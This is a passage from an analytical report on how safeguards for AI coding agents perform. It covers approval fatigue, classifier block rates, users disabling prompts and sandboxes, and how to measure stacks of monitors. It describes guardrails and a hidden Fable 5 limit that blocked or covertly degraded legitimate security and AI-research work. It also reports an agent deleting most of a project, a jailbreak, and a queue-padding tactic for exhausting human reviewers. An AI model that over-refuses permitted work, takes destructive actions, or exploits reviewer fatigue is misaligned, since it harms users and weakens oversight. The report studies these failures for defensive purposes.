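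The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete a two-by-two table of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

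People would have added little as a backup to the classifier. They stopped six (about 5%) of the 116 commands it allowed, but would have stopped about 16 if their catches had been independent of the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so asking a person to approve every command it allowed would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

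Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have gone through. Fatigue could explain more of the misses if attention had already dropped during the first few prompts, which Anthropic grouped as "early".

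The decline is also less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people at different points rather than tracking one person's attention over time. Anthropic did not report whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also did not report how many testers were in that group. If there were 100, five of them blocked the command, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

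The testers may also have done worse than developers would at work, because they had no project of their own to lose and a developer who knows a codebase may recognise a dangerous command more easily. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the article that announced auto mode as the new default. Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

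Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands (the false positive rate). A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have got the same 13.6% score.

### Why people miss dangers even when they are fresh

Some dangerous actions are hard to recognise from the approval prompt. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, most prompts in deployed products show only the raw command on a single line.

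Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know where its contents came from.

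Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the likely result | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

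The volunteers had only 12 decisions to make, so they had little time to grow tired, yet those with the shortest prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Extra information clearly helped, lowering that share to 33%. It was 24% when the same facts were better organised, but this further drop could be due to chance.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, about twice as long as with the short description. Even if a prompt helps people make 12 decisions, they could get tired or stop reading it if it appeared 100 times a day. Hossain and colleagues did not test long sessions.

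In another experiment, people blocked far more of the actions they should have. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who approved or refused each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

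This is consistent with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's descriptions were in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. People may check more carefully when refusing is often the right answer. The people in Yan's study also had to decide whether an action was part of the task, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command.

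Yan's study also gives a small test of whether fewer prompts help. For a second group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions automatically, so people saw ten prompts instead of 18. They still saw all seven overreaching actions and blocked 53.9% of them, a slightly smaller share than the first group. Removing harmless prompts did not improve people's decisions here, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

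### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, but a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only those would refuse 0.01%. Users refuse 3%, which is far more, so most refusals are probably about something other than danger, such as a command the user doesn't need.

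If Anthropic's testers had refused 3% of harmless prompts, a refusal would have multiplied the odds of danger by only about 4.5 (13.6% divided by 3%), compared with about 208 for the classifier in the section on precision. In that case, a log of users' refusals would be a poor guide to which actions were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything it shows them. But this doesn't establish that they read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them. A plan gives users more to disagree with because it involves choices about how to do the work, while a permission prompt usually concerns one small step in work they have already requested. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a revision.

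*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% approval for permission prompts, which would mean that refusals fell from 7% to 3%. People may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or the users who still see the prompts may differ from those who have moved to auto mode.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode by having a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

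Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real projects. But it covers only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, a smaller share of those flagged sessions would contain serious harm even if auto mode prevented none. The comparison also doesn't show whether the people who approved the harmful actions had grown tired or never understood what they were approving.

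### Code reviewers became more approving

People also review an agent's work after it finishes, often as a pull request, a proposed change that someone checks before it joins the shared code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews written over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents. The researchers put the reviews in order of each reviewer's experience and divided them into ten groups.

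| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. When all reviews are counted, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. About half of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

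The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. A growing queue of work is a more likely explanation than longer study of the code, since reviewers wrote less about it.

The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient about code in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so the rise is probably not due to their becoming easier to review.

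### Habituation or justified trust?

Two explanations fit these numbers. One is habituation, where people respond less to a request because they have seen many like it, whether or not it still deserves attention. The other is justified trust, where people check less because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because comments fell as approval rose. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

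The comments are weaker evidence of less careful review than they seem. Reviewers usually comment on things that need fixing, so better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. The code may have improved, since all four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't separate the effect of better code from that of less careful review.

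In an analysis that tried to separate each reviewer's experience from the date, experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. This counts against the idea that better agents raised everyone's approval rates at the same time. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers who also assign work to the agents may learn which tasks suit the agents. The code they review would then improve as they gained experience, and they would be right to approve more of it.

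Approval rates alone aren't enough to answer the question. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its changes and reviewers catch 80% of those mistakes, so 2% of changes contain an uncaught mistake. If the agent's rate of serious mistakes falls to 4% and reviewers relax until they catch only half, the uncaught rate is still 2%. If reviewers relax to the same level but the agent doesn't improve, the uncaught rate rises to 5%. The approval rate rises in both cases, but the project ends up with more bad code only in the second.

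Some evidence suggests that people's trust in agents is justified. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Stepping in less often makes sense if the agent needs less help.

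New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

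That reading is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that experienced users catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Users who have stopped approving individual steps also have more reason to interrupt, because they no longer get a prompt where they can object.

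Justified trust explains the decline among Anthropic's testers less well. An agent hardly improves within one session, and a run of harmless prompts is weak evidence about a rare danger. Even after fifty harmless prompts in a row, up to about 6% of prompts could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. Years of good experience with such agents would justify more trust, but a tester would have had that experience from the first prompt, so it wouldn't explain the later decline.

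Trust in an agent can also be justified for one kind of risk but not for another. Fixing 500 bugs correctly shows that an agent is good at fixing bugs, but it is little evidence of what the agent will do when an attacker plants instructions in a web page it reads.

### Does a visible failure restore attention?

If people relax when an agent succeeds, they might become careful again when it fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

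Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. A failure may therefore make people more attentive only briefly. The second result comes from just six people, and the different orders involved different tasks, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Across all tasks, people caught about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

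Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, so their attention did not simply decline over the session. In between, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They may have improved because they learned that the checks missed things, or just because they had more practice. Approval prompts rarely give this kind of feedback, since a user who approves a harmful command may not find out for weeks.

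Some effects could take years to appear. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents erodes the skills and attention people need to supervise them. They recommend that companies rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice in the underlying work. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did, but a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate effect.

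### How practitioners decide what to approve

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Survey answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
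| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra rights more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Most respondents vary how carefully they check. They relax when requests look familiar or when the agent works in a sandbox, and they look harder when an action could do damage. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided they notice which requests are dangerous. Most of Anthropic's testers missed the planted command, even though it was meant to be obvious. The testers were different people in an artificial setting, but their results are a reason not to take the 76.6% as proof that practitioners would catch a dangerous request.

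The answers also depend on how people see themselves. In another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, compared with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. The researchers recruited volunteers, partly through professional contacts and online groups, so people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

Some interviewees described habituation. One had worried about permissions at first but, after seeing many similar requests, "stopped caring". Others mentioned deadlines, including a practitioner with three hours to deliver something who described generating the code without reading it and testing it afterwards. Time pressure can make someone approve the first request of the day as quickly as the hundredth, so quick approval isn't always a sign of fatigue.

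Because of this, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some permission systems learn from a user's past decisions which actions to approve automatically. If the user approved 200 similar commands without reading them, the system would learn to approve the next one automatically, even though the user had never really considered whether to allow any of them.

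### A model in which more review can be less safe

If people do become less reliable as requests pile up, sending them more requests could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked through this idea with a simple model. A guard gives each action a risk score, allows the low-scoring actions and escalates the rest to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have reviewed so far:

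r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to that point the reviewer catches everything. After it, reliability falls by a fixed amount with each review until it reaches a floor, r_min. With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, it falls like this:

| Reviews so far | Chance of catching a dangerous action |
|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 100% |
| 35 | 80% |
| 50 | 50% |
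| 65 or more | 20% |

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, many of them ambiguous or deliberately disguised. Of these, 83 were labeled dangerous enough to need approval or a block. When the guard escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, because most of them reached a tired reviewer. The best result came when the guard escalated 80 actions (64%). In that case, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, including those the guard allowed by mistake.

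The best escalation rate depends on the reviewer's capacity:

| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating less helps because it moves dangerous actions forward in the queue. With C = 25, a dangerous action in 60th place has a 30% chance of being caught. If the guard allows 40 harmless actions ahead of it instead of escalating them, the dangerous one moves up to 20th place and the reviewer is certain to catch it.

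Escalating less makes the agent safer only if the guard is good enough at choosing which actions to leave out. If the guard picked the 80 actions at random and the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer would catch about 34 of the 83 dangerous actions. The reviewer would catch about 40 if the guard escalated everything, because even a tired reviewer catches one in five.

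An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by having the agent take many routine actions before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, a strict guard escalates 88% of routine actions. After 50 routine actions, the reviewer has seen 44 requests and has a 40% chance of approving the malicious one. A more lenient guard escalates 26%, so the reviewer has seen only 13 requests and still catches the malicious action. With the lenient guard, the attack starts to work only after more than about 100 routine actions.

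All of these results follow from fatigue that Turan assumed rather than measured. The simulation had no human reviewers, and Turan describes the results as a reason to run a human study. The model also has no breaks, so the simulated reviewer never recovers.

The most important assumption in Turan's model is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous actions early on and 5% after 50 prompts. A reviewer with those rates would catch about 10% of dangerous actions spread evenly over 125 requests. With a limit of 50 requests, the reviewer would catch 17% of the dangerous actions among them. If real reviewers are closer to those testers than to Turan's model, fewer prompts would help a little, but even a fresh reviewer would miss most dangerous actions.

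The labels are also uncertain. Turan alone decided which of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, then had a language model relabel them in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. The three simulated reviewers agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of the disagreement came from the roles themselves, and real reviewers might agree more or less than these did. Still, the pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. So for at least 42 actions, the pragmatic reviewer would count an alert as a false alarm and the cautious reviewer would count it as correct.

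## When do false alarms lead people to switch safeguards off?

Switching a monitor off is worse than having a tired reviewer, who still catches some dangerous actions. Many Claude Code users have switched off at least some permission prompts, and some security specialists have moved to less guarded models after false alarms blocked their work. It is harder to show that false alarms cause most of these decisions, because justified prompts interrupt people too.

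### What Claude Code users had switched off by June 2026

Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt, or use a bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission checks. Anthropic published figures for both as of June 2026.

| Setting | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
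| Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | 25% |

Many of the allow-rules were very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule permits nearly as much as a rule allowing any shell command, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one if the figures cover all users, but only about half did if they cover just those with a rule, which would be 24% of all users.

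The other two figures are also easy to misread. The 62% combines people who removed every check with people who silenced one kind of prompt, and it includes anyone who tried bypass mode once. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for it. If a tenth of users always started in bypass mode and each ran three times as many sessions as other users, their sessions would make up the whole 25%.

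These numbers show strong pressure to get rid of prompts, but not how much of it comes from false alarms. In Manual mode, a prompt usually appears because no rule allows the command, not because a monitor has judged it dangerous. A developer who wants an agent to work overnight has to remove the prompts even if every one concerns a real risk, because nobody will be there to answer. The customers Vorwerck interviewed complained mostly about waiting. At Gusto, work across several code repositories used to stall on requests for folder access. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and didn't want to click "approve" all day.

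An experiment could separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of the number of interruptions by giving two groups the same number of prompts but making more of one group's prompts about real dangers. If that group switched its prompts off less often, false alarms would have an effect beyond the interruptions they add. The introduction of auto mode can't separate the two effects, because auto mode reduces both false alarms and interruptions. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck.

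The old allow-rules also remain after the switch to auto mode, which suspends only the broadest ones until the user changes modes. A developer who leaves auto mode after a mistaken block may therefore return to a Manual mode that rarely asks for approval.

### Auto-approval in 290 reports of file misuse

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 products from February 2024 to March 2026. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approvals. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing any harm.

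The user's review, or lack of it, was a factor in 105 of the reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision, for example because it showed a routine-looking command that ran a script with harmful code inside. Six reports involved both problems. Failures in the products' own safeguards were a factor in 218 reports, and mistakes by the model were a factor in 168. Many reports had several causes.

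Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode. These similar figures don't show that bypassing adds little risk, because the reports cover many other products and mostly earlier dates, and people rarely file a report when an agent runs unchecked and nothing goes wrong.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything. This is plausible, but the 80 reports are cases where automatic approval contributed to misuse or a weakness, not a count of users who said they turned prompts off because of false alarms.

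Some of the reports link false alarms to users switching a safeguard off. A sandbox can block a harmless test suite or build, and many products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely. They count 41 reports of sandboxes poorly suited to the work, though some of those sandboxes were too loose rather than too strict.

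In another report, a user of Cursor disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. If the deletion happened after the clean-up, an exception that expired when the clean-up ended would have prevented it. In the reports of harm or attacks with a known outcome, 40% of the losses were unrecoverable.

### Leaving for a less guarded model

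Users can't turn off a classifier that runs on a provider's servers, but they can take their work to another model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did this in July 2026 while investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Its staff first sent their logs to leading commercial models for analysis. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

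The guardrails delayed the defence but did not stop it, because the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. They used it on their own infrastructure to analyse more than 17,000 logs, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Hugging Face wrote that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Other users had similar trouble with more ordinary work. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter in The Batch, describes a team that asked Claude Code and Codex to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped early and the other offered to continue with a weaker model, so the team switched. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer says Claude Code found a security flaw in his product before safeguards stopped the work. He used the open model GLM 5.3 to confirm and fix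 the flaw.

The users in all three cases chose to publish their stories, so the cases don't show how common such moves are. But they are better evidence about false alarms than the settings data, since these users wanted to keep working with the guarded model and left because it would not do legitimate work.

Changing models is also a much broader step than writing an allow-rule for one command. A user who switches because of one oversensitive monitor loses all of the provider's monitors for that work, including those that had never raised a false alarm.

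Other people keep the system but drop one monitor or raise its threshold. Security teams switch off noisy detection rules, and hospital staff have disabled alarms they found unsustainable. Owners can also loosen a monitor for everyone. For example, Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky cybersecurity exchanges as Fable 5's, but to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Loosening a monitor attracts less attention than switching it off because it still appears on the list of safeguards, but the effect can be large. In the first section's example, the higher threshold tripled the misses.

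### How Fable 5's hidden safeguards became visible

Fable 5's launch shows how one company responded when users objected to a safeguard. When the model came out on 9 June 2026, its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity used visible fallbacks, but users would not be told when the safeguard for requests about building frontier language models was applied. According to the original system card (the document that describes a model's safety tests), quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable would answer such requests itself but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

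Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected many of their complaints for Fortune. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the secret restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, objected that Fable would limit its help with the AI part of Alzheimer's research.

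The next day, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, the safeguard now "triggers fallback to an Opus model", as Fable 5's other classifiers do.

Most of this anger was about secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that the visible filters seemed quite sensitive and could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He asked why AI research didn't have a visible classifier too. His main complaint was that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. Users can't tell which answers a hidden false alarm has affected, as they could with a visible one, so they doubt every answer on the subject.

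The change may even have increased false alarms. Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards partly because they could be narrower, and when it gave them up, its spokesperson warned that "users may experience more false positives". Some users evidently preferred visible blocks even if they were more frequent. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

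How quickly Anthropic responded didn't depend on how many people were affected. Within two days, it changed a safeguard that affected 0.03% of traffic, but it took two months to loosen one that blocked almost every biology question. This is probably partly because Anthropic could reuse an existing visible fallback for the first, whereas making the biology classifier more accurate required retraining.

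The US export controls of June soon created pressure in the other direction, toward stricter safeguards. The controls were a response to a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work and found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still added the stricter cybersecurity classifier. Luta Security, a security company, argues that US developers are now under pressure to put oversensitive guardrails on every model to avoid similar treatment. A company in that position may accept many false alarms to avoid one conspicuous miss, even if some of its users leave.

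### Which conditions favour switching a safeguard off?

A simple cost comparison shows why a reasonable user might switch a safeguard off. Suppose a session has n interruptions that each cost the user c. Let q be the chance that the safeguard prevents a harmful action during the session, L the loss from that action, and s the share of the loss that would fall on the user. Switching the safeguard off saves the user money if

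n × c > q × s × L

If a session has 100 prompts, each takes five seconds and the developer's time costs $60 an hour, the prompts cost about $8. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, about 1% of sessions of 100 actions contain a harmful one. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would then prevent harm in about 0.14% of sessions. For a developer who would bear the whole loss, the prompts are worth their cost only if the average loss is above about $6,100. If the developer's employer or customers would bear nine tenths of the loss, it would have to be above about $61,000.

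With auto mode, however, the measured error rates and the ten-cent retry assumed earlier mean that a session's false alarms cost about four cents, and keeping the classifier on is worthwhile if the average loss is above about $5. Few users will do this calculation, and people may misjudge q badly because most sessions pass without harm. Still, the comparison suggests several conditions under which people are more likely to switch a safeguard off, though the evidence for them varies.

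| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms are frequent | Some evidence | Hospital staff disabled alarms, and users disabled sandboxes after repeated prompts |
| Interruptions are costly | Individual accounts | Complaints at Gusto and Nuro, and Hugging Face's need to respond to an attack |
| The off switch is easy to use | Mostly inference | Bypassing is common in Claude Code, where it is easy, but there is no comparison with a product that makes it hard |
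| There is no practical appeal | Individual accounts | Hugging Face and the ./techtipsy developer changed models |
| The costs fall on someone other than the safeguard's owner | Inference | Users lose time to false alarms, while the owner is blamed for misses |

The evidence shows that people switch safeguards off after many false alarms, but not how the chance of this rises with the false positive rate. A company therefore can't look up how low the rate must be for people to leave safeguards on.

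Safeguards are easy to switch off in Claude Code, where users can change modes with a keyboard shortcut or choose "don't ask again" when they have already been interrupted. There is a small piece of evidence from Nuro that a barrier to switching safeguards off can help. The company thought it too dangerous to let engineers skip permissions entirely, so one of them began building an automated reviewer that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. However, a barrier can also push people towards another product, as happened when users could not turn off Fable 5's classifiers.

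An appeal helps only if it is resolved in time. Anthropic offers exemptions for cybersecurity work, but the ./techtipsy developer objected that applicants must wait several business days, provide identification and give up exemptions from data retention, and might still be refused. Hugging Face could not have waited several days during an attack. A faster process might have kept either of them as a user, but this is an inference because neither account describes one.

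The last condition can make a safeguard too strict as well as easy to abandon. When a classifier blocks a legitimate request, the user doesn't get an answer, but the provider loses relatively little. By contrast, Anthropic had to suspend two models for more than two weeks after the Amazon report. The provider therefore has a reason to keep the monitor strict, and the user has a reason to avoid it. When a company monitors its own agents, false alarms and misses both hurt the company, but they may still affect different people, with developers losing time to false alarms and the security team answering for misses.

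### When a looser monitor protects more people

Loosening an over-strict monitor can improve safety if enough people would otherwise abandon it. Suppose a monitor has recall R and people switch it off in a share b of sessions. If those sessions are as dangerous as the rest, the share of dangerous actions it catches overall is

(1 − b) × R

In Anthropic's small test set, the strict first stage of Claude Code's action classifier caught 93.4% of the dangerous actions, while both stages together caught 83% but raised far fewer false alarms. If false alarms led people to switch off the first stage used alone in more than about 11% of sessions, and nobody switched off the two-stage version, the two-stage version would catch more dangerous actions overall. If people switched off the first stage in 25% of sessions, it would catch only 70%.

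Bypassing safeguards would matter even more if people did it mostly during risky work. Developers who administer servers may get more false alarms than those who edit documents, and they can do more damage when no monitor is running.

Some accounts suggest that a less disruptive monitor keeps people from bypassing checks. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. One Gusto engineer wanted the speed of bypass mode but preferred auto mode for its protection against hostile instructions. For work on live infrastructure, he checks each of the agent's actions by hand. A default that interrupts less may leave people more willing to review the few actions that matter most. But Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, and it didn't publish how often people used bypass mode before and after the change.

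A safeguard can interrupt users less often without a higher threshold. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can edit and delete files there without asking, because the originals remain intact. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, since nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but they interrupted the user less with it. Another 11 tasks had hidden side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review.

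When a strict rule blocks legitimate work, how the user gets around it can matter as much as the rule itself. In auto mode, the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user with a legitimate reason to do this can run the command personally and keep the classifier for everything else, or leave auto mode and lose it for the rest of the work too.

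The case for loosening is weaker for monitors that protect other people from the user. A developer who switches off an action classifier puts their own files and systems at greater risk, but an honest biologist who leaves Fable 5 for a less guarded model doesn't help attackers, although useful research may suffer. A looser biology classifier would win back some honest users, but it might also let attackers get more help from a stronger model. The number of people who leave is therefore a poor measure of lost safety here, and the classifier's owner has to weigh the benefits to legitimate users against the extra misuse.

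## How should a whole set of monitors be measured and tuned?

A company that runs several monitors needs to know how often, together, they interrupt harmless work, and what it would lose by removing one of them. Testing each monitor alone doesn't measure either. When run together, Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards stopped far more harmless prompts than expected from separate tests. Attacks also succeeded more often than expected. For a stack of six safeguards, the estimate from separate tests was 47% of harmful requests, but attacks on the assembled stack succeeded on 57%.

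### Running the full stack on ordinary work

A company can measure its stack in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent sessions, and keep every request, action and tool result.
2. Run the full stack on them with blocking switched off, and record every monitor's verdict on every action. Include the monitors that would normally not run because an earlier one had already decided.
3. Have people label every flagged action and a random sample of the others, without seeing the verdicts.
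4. Run the same stack, at the same settings, on a separate set of dangerous actions. Ordinary work contains too few of them to measure misses.
5. Give agents a set of tasks with the stack on and again with it off, and compare how many they finish. Old logs can't show what an agent would have done after a block.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for Uber's customer-facing agents. A stronger model judges each sampled interaction without seeing the guardrail's verdict. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and check a sample of those where they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss errors that the model and the guardrail share.

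New monitors at Uber first run in shadow mode, where they judge live traffic but can't block anything. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a check for repeated boilerplate text that raised a false alarm on its first day in shadow mode. It fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared, and would have done so every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the 26-day shadow trial that followed.

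The results of the five steps, together with records of what users and reviewers do, give these measures:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per action | Harmless actions flagged / harmless actions checked | A low rate can still affect most long sessions |
| False alarms per session | Harmless sessions with at least one / all harmless sessions | One alarm counts the same as twenty |
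| False alarms per reviewer hour | False alarms sent to people / hours spent reviewing | It rises if reviewers rush, even if the monitors haven't changed |
| Precision | True alerts / all alerts | A test set full of dangerous actions makes it look far too high |
| Override rate | Alerts that people overrule / alerts that people see | People also overrule correct alerts |
| Task completion | Tasks finished with the stack on, compared with off | Some tasks would have failed anyway |
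| Switch-off share | Users who turned a monitor off / users who could | It leaves out people who moved to another product |

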